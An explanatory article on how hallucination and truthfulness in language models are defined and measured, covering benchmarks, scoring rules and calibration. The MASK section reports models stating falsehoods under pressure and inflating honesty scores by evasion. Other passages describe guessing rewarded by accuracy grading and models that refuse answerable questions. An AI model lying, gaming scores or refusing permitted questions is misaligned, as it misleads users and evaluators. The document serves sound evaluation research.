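# Measuring truthfulness and hallucination in large language models

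## What counts as a hallucination, and what truthfulness means

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in reply to a user's request. Such programs give false answers in the same confident, grammatical prose as true ones. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false or lacks support in the evidence it should rest on. To measure how often hallucinations occur, a tester needs a set of questions, a reference answer for each (the answer the test treats as correct) and a scoring rule. The tester must first decide what counts as a hallucination. Researchers define the term differently, so the same answer can be a hallucination in one test and acceptable in another.

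### From word probabilities to false statements

A language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit human-written text. The model learns grammar well because every document is an example of it, but a particular person's birthday may appear in only one document or none. After the words "His birthday is", a model without that fact still spreads its probability over the dates of the year, and the sentence it produces is well formed whether or not the date is right.

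In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They also prove that errors of this kind will appear even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their argument starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. If the model's own probabilities are used to sort an even mix of the two, the share of invalid statements in the text the model produces is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly. The bound holds where wrong alternatives far outnumber right ones (each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates) and where the model's probabilities fit the training data reasonably well. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, it implies that if 20% of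 them occur exactly once in the training data, one should expect false output on at least 20% of them. The result concerns the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Errors are still avoidable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none.

### Truthfulness, honesty and the MASK benchmark

Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's statements are true, regardless of what the model internally represents as true. Honesty is the degree to which its statements match what it represents as true. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Most tests only compare answers with the facts, so they cannot be used to determine whether a false answer is a mistake or a lie.

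*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A human-written pressure prompt sets up a situation in which a false value would serve some purpose. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests for doctored statistics. Separately, the testers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief if they agree, and record that the model has no belief if they conflict. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another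 model's output) extracts the value from each response, and a program compares the values.

Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%. If a model gives 11.4% in all its neutral answers but 4% under pressure, its belief is accurate, but the test records a lie because the statement differs from the belief. If it gives 15% throughout, the test records an honest answer and an inaccurate belief. If it gives 15% in the neutral answers and 11.4% under pressure, the test records a lie even though the statement is true.

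In Ren and colleagues' main table, which covers models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). This is good evidence against using a truthfulness score as a stand-in for an honesty score.

A model can raise its honesty score by avoiding the question, because the score is one minus the rate of lying, and neither evasions nor missing beliefs count as lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, although no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones only 86.4% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference. The ordinary definition of lying also includes intent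 to deceive, which the researchers wrote into the scenarios but did not measure.

### Factuality, faithfulness and the evidence for a claim

Factuality means that a statement agrees with the facts about the world at a stated time. Faithfulness means that a document the model was given or retrieved supports the statement, whether or not the document is true. To test either one, the tester compares a claim (one statement that can be checked by itself) with a body of evidence. The evidence may support the claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) uses these three outcomes to compare hallucination tests.

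A source text in Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, serves to show how the two properties come apart. According to this text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. Taken literally, the second half is wrong, because the first known outbreaks of Ebola date from 1976. Imagine a summary of the text with these four sentences, of which the second follows an example in the survey:

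| Sentence in the summary | Relation to the source text | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Supported | Yes |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | Contradicted | No |
| The vaccine's trade name is Ervebo. | Undetermined | Yes |
| The initial Ebola outbreak was in 2014. | Supported | No |

The sentence about the 2014 outbreak passes a test of faithfulness but fails a test of factuality, and the sentence about the trade name does the opposite. A claim can even contradict its source and still be true, as when a document says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars and the model answers that they were held in Paris.

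The hallucination rate, meaning the share of responses or claims that a test counts as hallucinated, depends on these choices, so it means little without its denominator and its rule for undetermined claims. If only contradictions of the source count, the rate for this summary is one claim in four, or 25%. If undetermined claims count as well, it is 50%. A test that counts false claims instead also gives 50%, but one of the two claims it counts is different. If the test scores whole responses and fails any response with a single bad claim, the rate is 100%.

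### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the early research on hallucination dealt with summaries and translations, which can always be compared with a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents the source document and extrinsic if it adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. In one of the paper's examples, an article about a London mayoral election did not mention the year, and a machine summary added "2016", which was correct but still an extrinsic hallucination.

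Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine summaries and the introductory sentence by the BBC's own journalist, and had three people mark every unsupported passage. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination. So did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, because journalists add what they know. The annotators then looked for evidence outside the article for the additions in the machine summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues argued that a correct addition is acceptable if it makes a better summary, but conceded that researchers had no consensus on this. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat even correct additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source, and that they tolerate such additions more in open conversation than in summaries.

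Later researchers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that cannot be verified from it. Some cases change category as a result. For example, one machine summary described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because it garbles terms from the article. But by their own account, the article merely fails to confirm the phrase, so it would be extrinsic under the newer definition.

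A chatbot often has no source document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaced the earlier pair of categories with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, and broadened the second to include departures from the user's instructions and contradictions within an answer. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true but counts as a faithfulness hallucination because the model didn't translate the question. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division.

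Other authors check a model's output against its training data when there is no source document. In HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), extrinsic hallucination means inconsistency with the training data, so an outdated answer that matches the data is a factual error, not a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. *Innovation* (2026) adopts a mathematical framework from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala in which hallucination does not depend on truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for contradictions of the user's prompt, such as a wrong count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and apply "extrinsic" to contradictions of either the training data or external reality.

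According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the schemes overlap because researchers are still settling on categories. Definitions based on training data are also hard to use in testing, since few people outside the company that trained a model can search that data. A test report that states which evidence was used and how undetermined claims were treated is clearer than one that relies on the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic."

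### The case for "confabulation"

Some authors would drop the word hallucination. In psychiatry it means a perception without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer confabulation, the clinical term for producing a false memory without intending to deceive. Patients with severe memory loss fill the gaps with coherent stories they believe, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* also compares this condition with the errors of language models. Smith and colleagues admit that confabulation is a less familiar and less vivid word. The term also implies a comparison with human memory, which Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, accept only as an explanatory analogy.

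A narrower use of the word "confabulation" matters more for measurement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random draws. For example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib, with identical instructions, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats consistently, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays look like confabulation in this sense. Asking the same question several times can expose confabulation but not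 a learned misconception, which the model repeats each time.

### The parties behind an answer

Suppose a tool drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital doctors. The model builder is the company that trained the general language model behind the tool. The developer is a second company, which built the tool on that model. Its engineers write the standing instructions, choose which records the model receives, and decide whether the doctor sees the original beside the summary. The end user is the doctor who reads the summary and acts on it. If the record lists the wrong allergy, a faithful summary repeats the error, and training the model better would not fix it. One company can also fill two of these roles. In the birthday example, DeepSeek trained the model and also runs the app that Kalai and colleagues used to ask their question.

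Misinformation means false or misleading claims in circulation, whoever or whatever produced them. A hallucination also becomes misinformation when it spreads, for example when someone posts a model's false claim about a vaccine and others share it. A wrong summary that stays in one patient's file is a hallucination but not misinformation.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

A detector is any automatic method that marks output as probably false or unsupported. Many detectors give each answer a score and mark those above a threshold the user chooses. The ten answers below have invented scores, where a higher score means more suspect.

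| Answer | True or false | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Edison invented the telephone. | False | 0.95 |
| Cape Town hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. | False | 0.90 |
| The Nile flows into the Mediterranean. | True | 0.80 |
| If 2x + 3 = 11, then x = 3. | False | 0.70 |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | True | 0.60 |
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2021. | True | 0.45 |
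| The word DEEPSEEK contains two Ds. | False | 0.40 |
| The word LADDER contains two Ds. | True | 0.30 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | True | 0.20 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | True | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector marks the first five answers. Precision, the share of marked answers that are false, is 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall, the share of false answers that the detector marks, is 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

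At a threshold of 0.85, the detector marks only the first two answers. Precision rises to 1.00 and recall drops to 0.50. F1 is again 0.67, even though a doctor who wants every error flagged and an editor who wants no false alarms would judge the two settings very differently. F1 also depends on which class the tester is looking for. If the task is to pick out the true answers instead of the false ones, the same detector has an F1 of 0.73 at the 0.5 threshold.

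AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. A perfect detector scores 1, and chance gives 0.5. Four false and six true answers make 24 pairs. The Edison and Cape Town answers each outrank all six true answers, the equation outranks five, and the DEEPSEEK answer outranks three. The detector therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

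Precision, unlike recall and AUROC, changes with the proportion of false answers in the test. If the test had ten times as many true answers, with the same spread of scores, the detector would still catch three of the four false answers at the 0.5 threshold, and its AUROC would still be 0.83. But it would also mark 20 true answers as false, and precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.13.

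## Choosing the questions and the reference answers

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions it is given, and harder questions produce a higher rate. A tester can ask about facts that many people look up, facts that few web pages mention, matters that people often get wrong, or things that do not exist. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of the first kind, with questions that reflect the interests of many users and answers that Wikipedia supports. Each question is about a fact that never changes or includes a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

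### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat falsehoods that people often write. A model trained to imitate human text may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because many texts claim it. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and gave each question a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source. They counted a claim as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so a claim that was true only within astrology counted as false.

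The researchers judged the models' answers by hand. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the participant. The human figures come from this one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

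Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. The finding applies to models of that time; models released soon afterward that were trained on human feedback or had access to a web browser scored higher, and size helped again among the largest of them.

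### Criticism of TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher look at 100 of the questions, each with one true and one false reference answer. The researcher disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of these questions, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

In 2025, Bang and colleagues reported more serious problems. They ran Llama 3.1 405B on the multiple-choice version of the test, which most papers use. In this version, a program computes how probable the model finds each reference answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Bang and colleagues judged that more than 200 of the responses marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct, because the probability depends on an answer's tone as well as its content. They also found doubtful reference answers. According to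 one, recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out, and the question doesn't mention recreational use.

A 2025 update to TruthfulQA replaced the multiple-choice version with pairs of one true and one false answer, after other researchers had shown that test-taking tricks such as picking the odd one out worked well. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested the 790 new pairs with a simple classifier trained on six features of the answer's wording, including length, hedging words and number of negations, without the question. The classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some of this pattern is natural, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no", but a model can use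 it to beat chance without knowing the facts. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern until the classifier did little better than chance (AUROC 0.528), which left 476 pairs.

The same check gave a much worse result for the question-answering part of HaluEval, a widely used hallucination test. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true answers average 2.3, and the six features reach an AUROC of 0.973.

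### SimpleQA and the single correct answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presented SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change. Question writers asked "which city" instead of "where", and a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. They could not add "as of 2023" to fix a question whose answer might change. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that the test would be fair to any model with training data up to that date.

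Each question's writer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites.

To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader was at fault in 15 cases and the third person in 13. In the other 28, the question or its reference answer was at fault, which gives an error rate of about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For another, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The check cannot find an error that all three people made, for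 instance by reading the same wrong page, so the true rate may be higher.

### Questions selected because a model fails them

SimpleQA's writers also saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. In the first comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 38.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures are a poor guide to how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues took the low scores of the Claude models as a sign that the questions were hard for models from any developer. That is plausible, but measuring how much the selection lowered each model's score would require a comparable set of unselected questions.

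Lin and colleagues tested some of their draft questions for TruthfulQA on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On the full set, GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.209, and GPT-J, a much smaller model from another developer, had 0.261. On the 380 untested questions, GPT-3 scored 0.284 and GPT-J scored 0.287. Almost all of GPT-J's lead therefore came from the questions filtered using GPT-3.

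Keeping only the questions that a model misses also raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the model answers 60% of the other 980 correctly. It misses 392 of those, and it also appears to miss the 20 faulty questions if it never gives the wrong reference answer. This leaves 412 questions, and the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 4.9%.

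### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The table gives the main steps and the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each. F1 here combines the share of correct answers among all questions with the share among those the model attempted, instead of precision and recall.

| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
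|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page and remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of them | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
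| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of its answers were dates. Its grading of numbers was also too strict. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the grader rejected a model's answer of 8,333. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Removing doubtful questions and accepting near-correct numbers raised the same Gemini model's score by 4.4 points.

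Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their reference answers conflicted with other sources. That share is far higher than the 3% Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures measure different things, since a reference answer can be right even when another source contradicts it. The earlier steps had also favoured questions that three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) all got wrong, and such questions are more likely to be faulty.

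This selection may have affected the scores. GPT-4o's F1 is 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to one of the selecting models, are 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher on the new set. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 1.4 points lower, so the pattern is not uniform.

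Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without web search in the 2025 results, at 55.6%. Models that could search had nearly perfect scores, so the set only measures what a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that the best models are approaching the ceiling of the original SimpleQA.

### How wrong reference answers can reverse a ranking

On SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's o3 answered 516 of the 1,000 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 509. Suppose 30 of the reference answers were wrong, matching the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated for the original set. Each model would have lost credit for true answers that differed from the reference and gained credit for false answers that matched it. The adjustments below are invented.

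| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked correct | 516 | 509 |
| False answers that matched a wrong reference | −6 | −3 |
| True answers that the test marked wrong | +8 | +16 |
| Correct answers after repair | 518 | 522 |

GPT-5 now leads by four questions instead of trailing by seven. In the most extreme case, one model repeats all 30 wrong references and the other gives all 30 true answers, so correcting the references shifts the gap between them by 60 questions, or six percentage points. Real shifts will usually be smaller, because models often make the same mistakes. A tester can save work by rechecking only the questions the two models answered differently, including those where both were marked wrong. Where the answers agree, correcting the reference changes both scores equally, so the gap stays the same.

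Even with perfect reference answers, a lead of seven questions out of 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, would be weak evidence of a real difference. When scores are near 50%, the random choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

### Leakage into training data

Model builders collect training text from the web, where many tests are published with their answers. A model may then repeat a memorised answer, and its score will overstate how well it answers questions it has not seen. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice tests, found 47% of its sample of TruthfulQA questions online. Models may have trained on these questions, but finding them online does not prove that any particular model did.

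Model developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites research in which paraphrased or translated questions passed the usual filters. Training on these questions allowed a model with only 13 billion parameters to match GPT-4 on the leaked tests. Leakage can also favour some models over others. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on one tax-law test at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1.

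Researchers can check for leakage by hiding part of a test item, such as an answer option, and asking the model to reconstruct it. If the rest of the item gives no clue to the hidden part, a model that succeeds has probably seen the item before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to three recent models, which succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established tests.

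Badly written questions can affect a benchmark's results more than leaked ones. When *BenchMarker* removed the leaked questions from its 12 tests, the ranking of models did not change, but removing badly written questions changed it by more than chance would explain.

### Regenerated questions in HalluLens

Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens so that a tester can generate new questions for every evaluation. For its short-answer task, a program draws 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten levels of difficulty. The level depends on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links, which roughly indicates how often its content appears in training data. A language model writes a question about one section of each page, then separately answers it from that section. The program discards any question that cannot be answered from the section, and any answer longer than ten words.

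New questions would be of little use if scores varied widely between sets, but over three runs the average standard deviation was less than 1.01%. The researchers checked a sample of the automatic reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct, an error rate close to SimpleQA's. Regenerating the questions prevents a model from memorising them, but it can still memorise the facts. The designers want the facts to be in the training data because they define this kind of hallucination as a departure from that data.

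In the 2025 results, GPT-4o declined to answer 4.1% of the questions and was wrong on 45.2% of those it attempted. Llama 3.1 405B was wrong on 26.8% of its attempts, but declined to answer 56.8% of the questions. GPT-4o therefore answered 52.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 31.6% for Llama. On another task, with paragraph-long answers, GPT-4o also had the highest share of claims supported by Wikipedia, at 71.0%.

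### Questions about things that do not exist

HalluLens also asks about invented things, for which any description is a hallucination. A program creates names by swapping parts of the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checks a database to make sure that the new names, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal, don't belong to anything real. Language models invent a second set of businesses, events and products, and a web search confirms that nobody uses the names. The score is the share of questions that a model answers as if the thing were real.

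| Model | Altered names of species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

A low figure does not prove that a model can recognize questions it cannot answer. Llama 3.1 8B does well here, but it also declined 83.1% of the short questions that had answers. Google's Gemma models refused every question about an invented medicine, but they also refuse questions about real medicines. A test with invented names therefore needs a matching set of real ones, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

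### PRISM and the causes of errors

A wrong answer in most of these tests does not reveal why the model failed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to separate the causes through the choice of questions. Their 9,448 items fall into four groups:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model never learned the fact. The items use news from March to November 2025, after most of the tested models' training data ended, as well as fictional entities and private information.
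- **Wrong knowledge:** the model learned something false or outdated. The items cover obscure facts and easily confused names, and 471 of them come from TruthfulQA.
- **Reasoning errors:** the prompt contains all the necessary facts, and the model has to combine them.
- **Instruction errors:** the model has to obey rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models and averaged each model's hallucination rates across the four groups. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average at 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 15.6%. Most models had low rates for missing knowledge and differed more on wrong knowledge and reasoning. In smaller tests, three common remedies (adding examples to the prompt, training on instructions and training on reasoning) did not bring steady improvement in all four groups.

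The average is hard to compare with other hallucination rates, because a true answer that breaks a word limit counts against the model. The questions are also built on assumptions about why models fail. For example, a model can fail a reasoning item because it misread an instruction, and questions about news from 2025 will stop testing missing knowledge once newer models have trained on that news.

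### Tests in Persian and Bengali

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are in English. *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) notes that a score on an English test does not show how well a system detects hallucinations in Bengali. A translated test would also keep the original's choice of topics.

*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) started from Persian material instead. According to the 2025 preprint, it used one existing collection of news articles with summaries and another of questions with answers. A language model wrote false versions of the answers and summaries, a filter kept the most believable ones, and people checked the result. Annotators also marked the questions about Persian culture so that a tester can score them separately. The 12 models in the study generally struggled to recognise the false text. Models built specially for Persian did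 not do significantly better than the others, so a tester can't assume that a local model is the safer choice.

BenHalluEval does something similar for Bengali and adds questions that mix Bengali with English. It separately counts how often a model accepts a false answer and how often it rejects a correct one, so a model can't do well on both counts by calling every answer a hallucination.

Both tests measure whether a model recognises false text, which is a different skill from not producing it. They also depend on false answers written by a language model, which can differ in style from true ones. In MedHallu, a medical test of this kind, Namjoo and colleagues used six wording features alone to tell false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.821. Anyone who builds such a test in a new language should run the same check before using it.

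## Scoring correct answers, errors and refusals

A model can answer a test question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Testers can combine the counts of these three outcomes into a score in several ways, and the choice of score can change how models rank.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In OpenAI's announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Every score in this table is calculated from those six figures.

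| Score | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |
| Right answers among attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| F1 of the two shares of right answers | 30% | 24% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers among attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
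| Wrong answers among all responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points on accuracy but trails it on every other score. If each correct answer earns one point, o4-mini stays ahead only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points.

The last three rows count the same errors against different denominators. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to 26% of all questions, and 54% of the answers it gave were wrong. When it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 33% of the time and abstained the rest of the time. The OpenAI announcement treats the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, reports errors as a share of attempted questions, and AA-Omniscience, a large test of factual recall, reports them as a share of responses that were not correct.

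### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests report accuracy alone, so an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess might be right, so on average it never scores lower than an abstention. Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 birthdays it does not know. If it guesses at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, it should score about three points and make about 997 false statements, which the test does not penalize.

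Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot because scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. They imagine one model that abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a second that is identical except that it guesses when unsure. The second model gets the higher accuracy. A company that uses accuracy to choose between versions of its model, or to advertise the result, will therefore tend to favour the one that guesses.

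The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine mark each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and a program checks whether the repair works. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Language models also grade several of the other tests, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which slightly increases the reward for guessing.

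Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but the practice has continued. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs HLE-Diamond, a revised version of one of the ten. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the prompt asks the model for an answer and a confidence score, but the company reports the share of correct first answers as the result.

### Penalties and stated thresholds

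The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Some entrance exams do this, such as India's JEE, or used to, such as the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above t. If that chance is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is smaller. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

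| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20 | Answer |

The paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At a threshold of 0, errors carry no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

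With a penalty of 3 points per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA answers would score −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini's would score −201. But the models were not told about a penalty, and they might have abstained more often if they had been. The proposal therefore puts the threshold in the instructions. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores better if the penalty is high and worse if it is low, so no model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the threshold means one model can adjust to each threshold and score best at all of them.

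The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. A doctor looking up a dose might want a threshold of 0.99, at which an error loses 99 points, while someone brainstorming titles for a talk may not mind errors. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to fit the penalty to every use, and suggest that even arbitrary thresholds would be fair if everyone can see them. They also want the thresholds added to established tests such as SWE-bench, because penalties in specialised hallucination tests don't remove the incentive to guess on other tests.

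### Calibration and how to measure it

A threshold helps only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.

One common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester asks the model for an answer and a confidence, groups the answers by confidence, and compares the confidence in each group with the share that was right. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. In this invented example, a model has answered 100 questions:

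| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 |
| 55% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 14 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would make the model look better calibrated than it is. Its average confidence was 79% and its accuracy was 73%, a gap of only 6 points, because underconfidence in the third group partly offset overconfidence in the other two.

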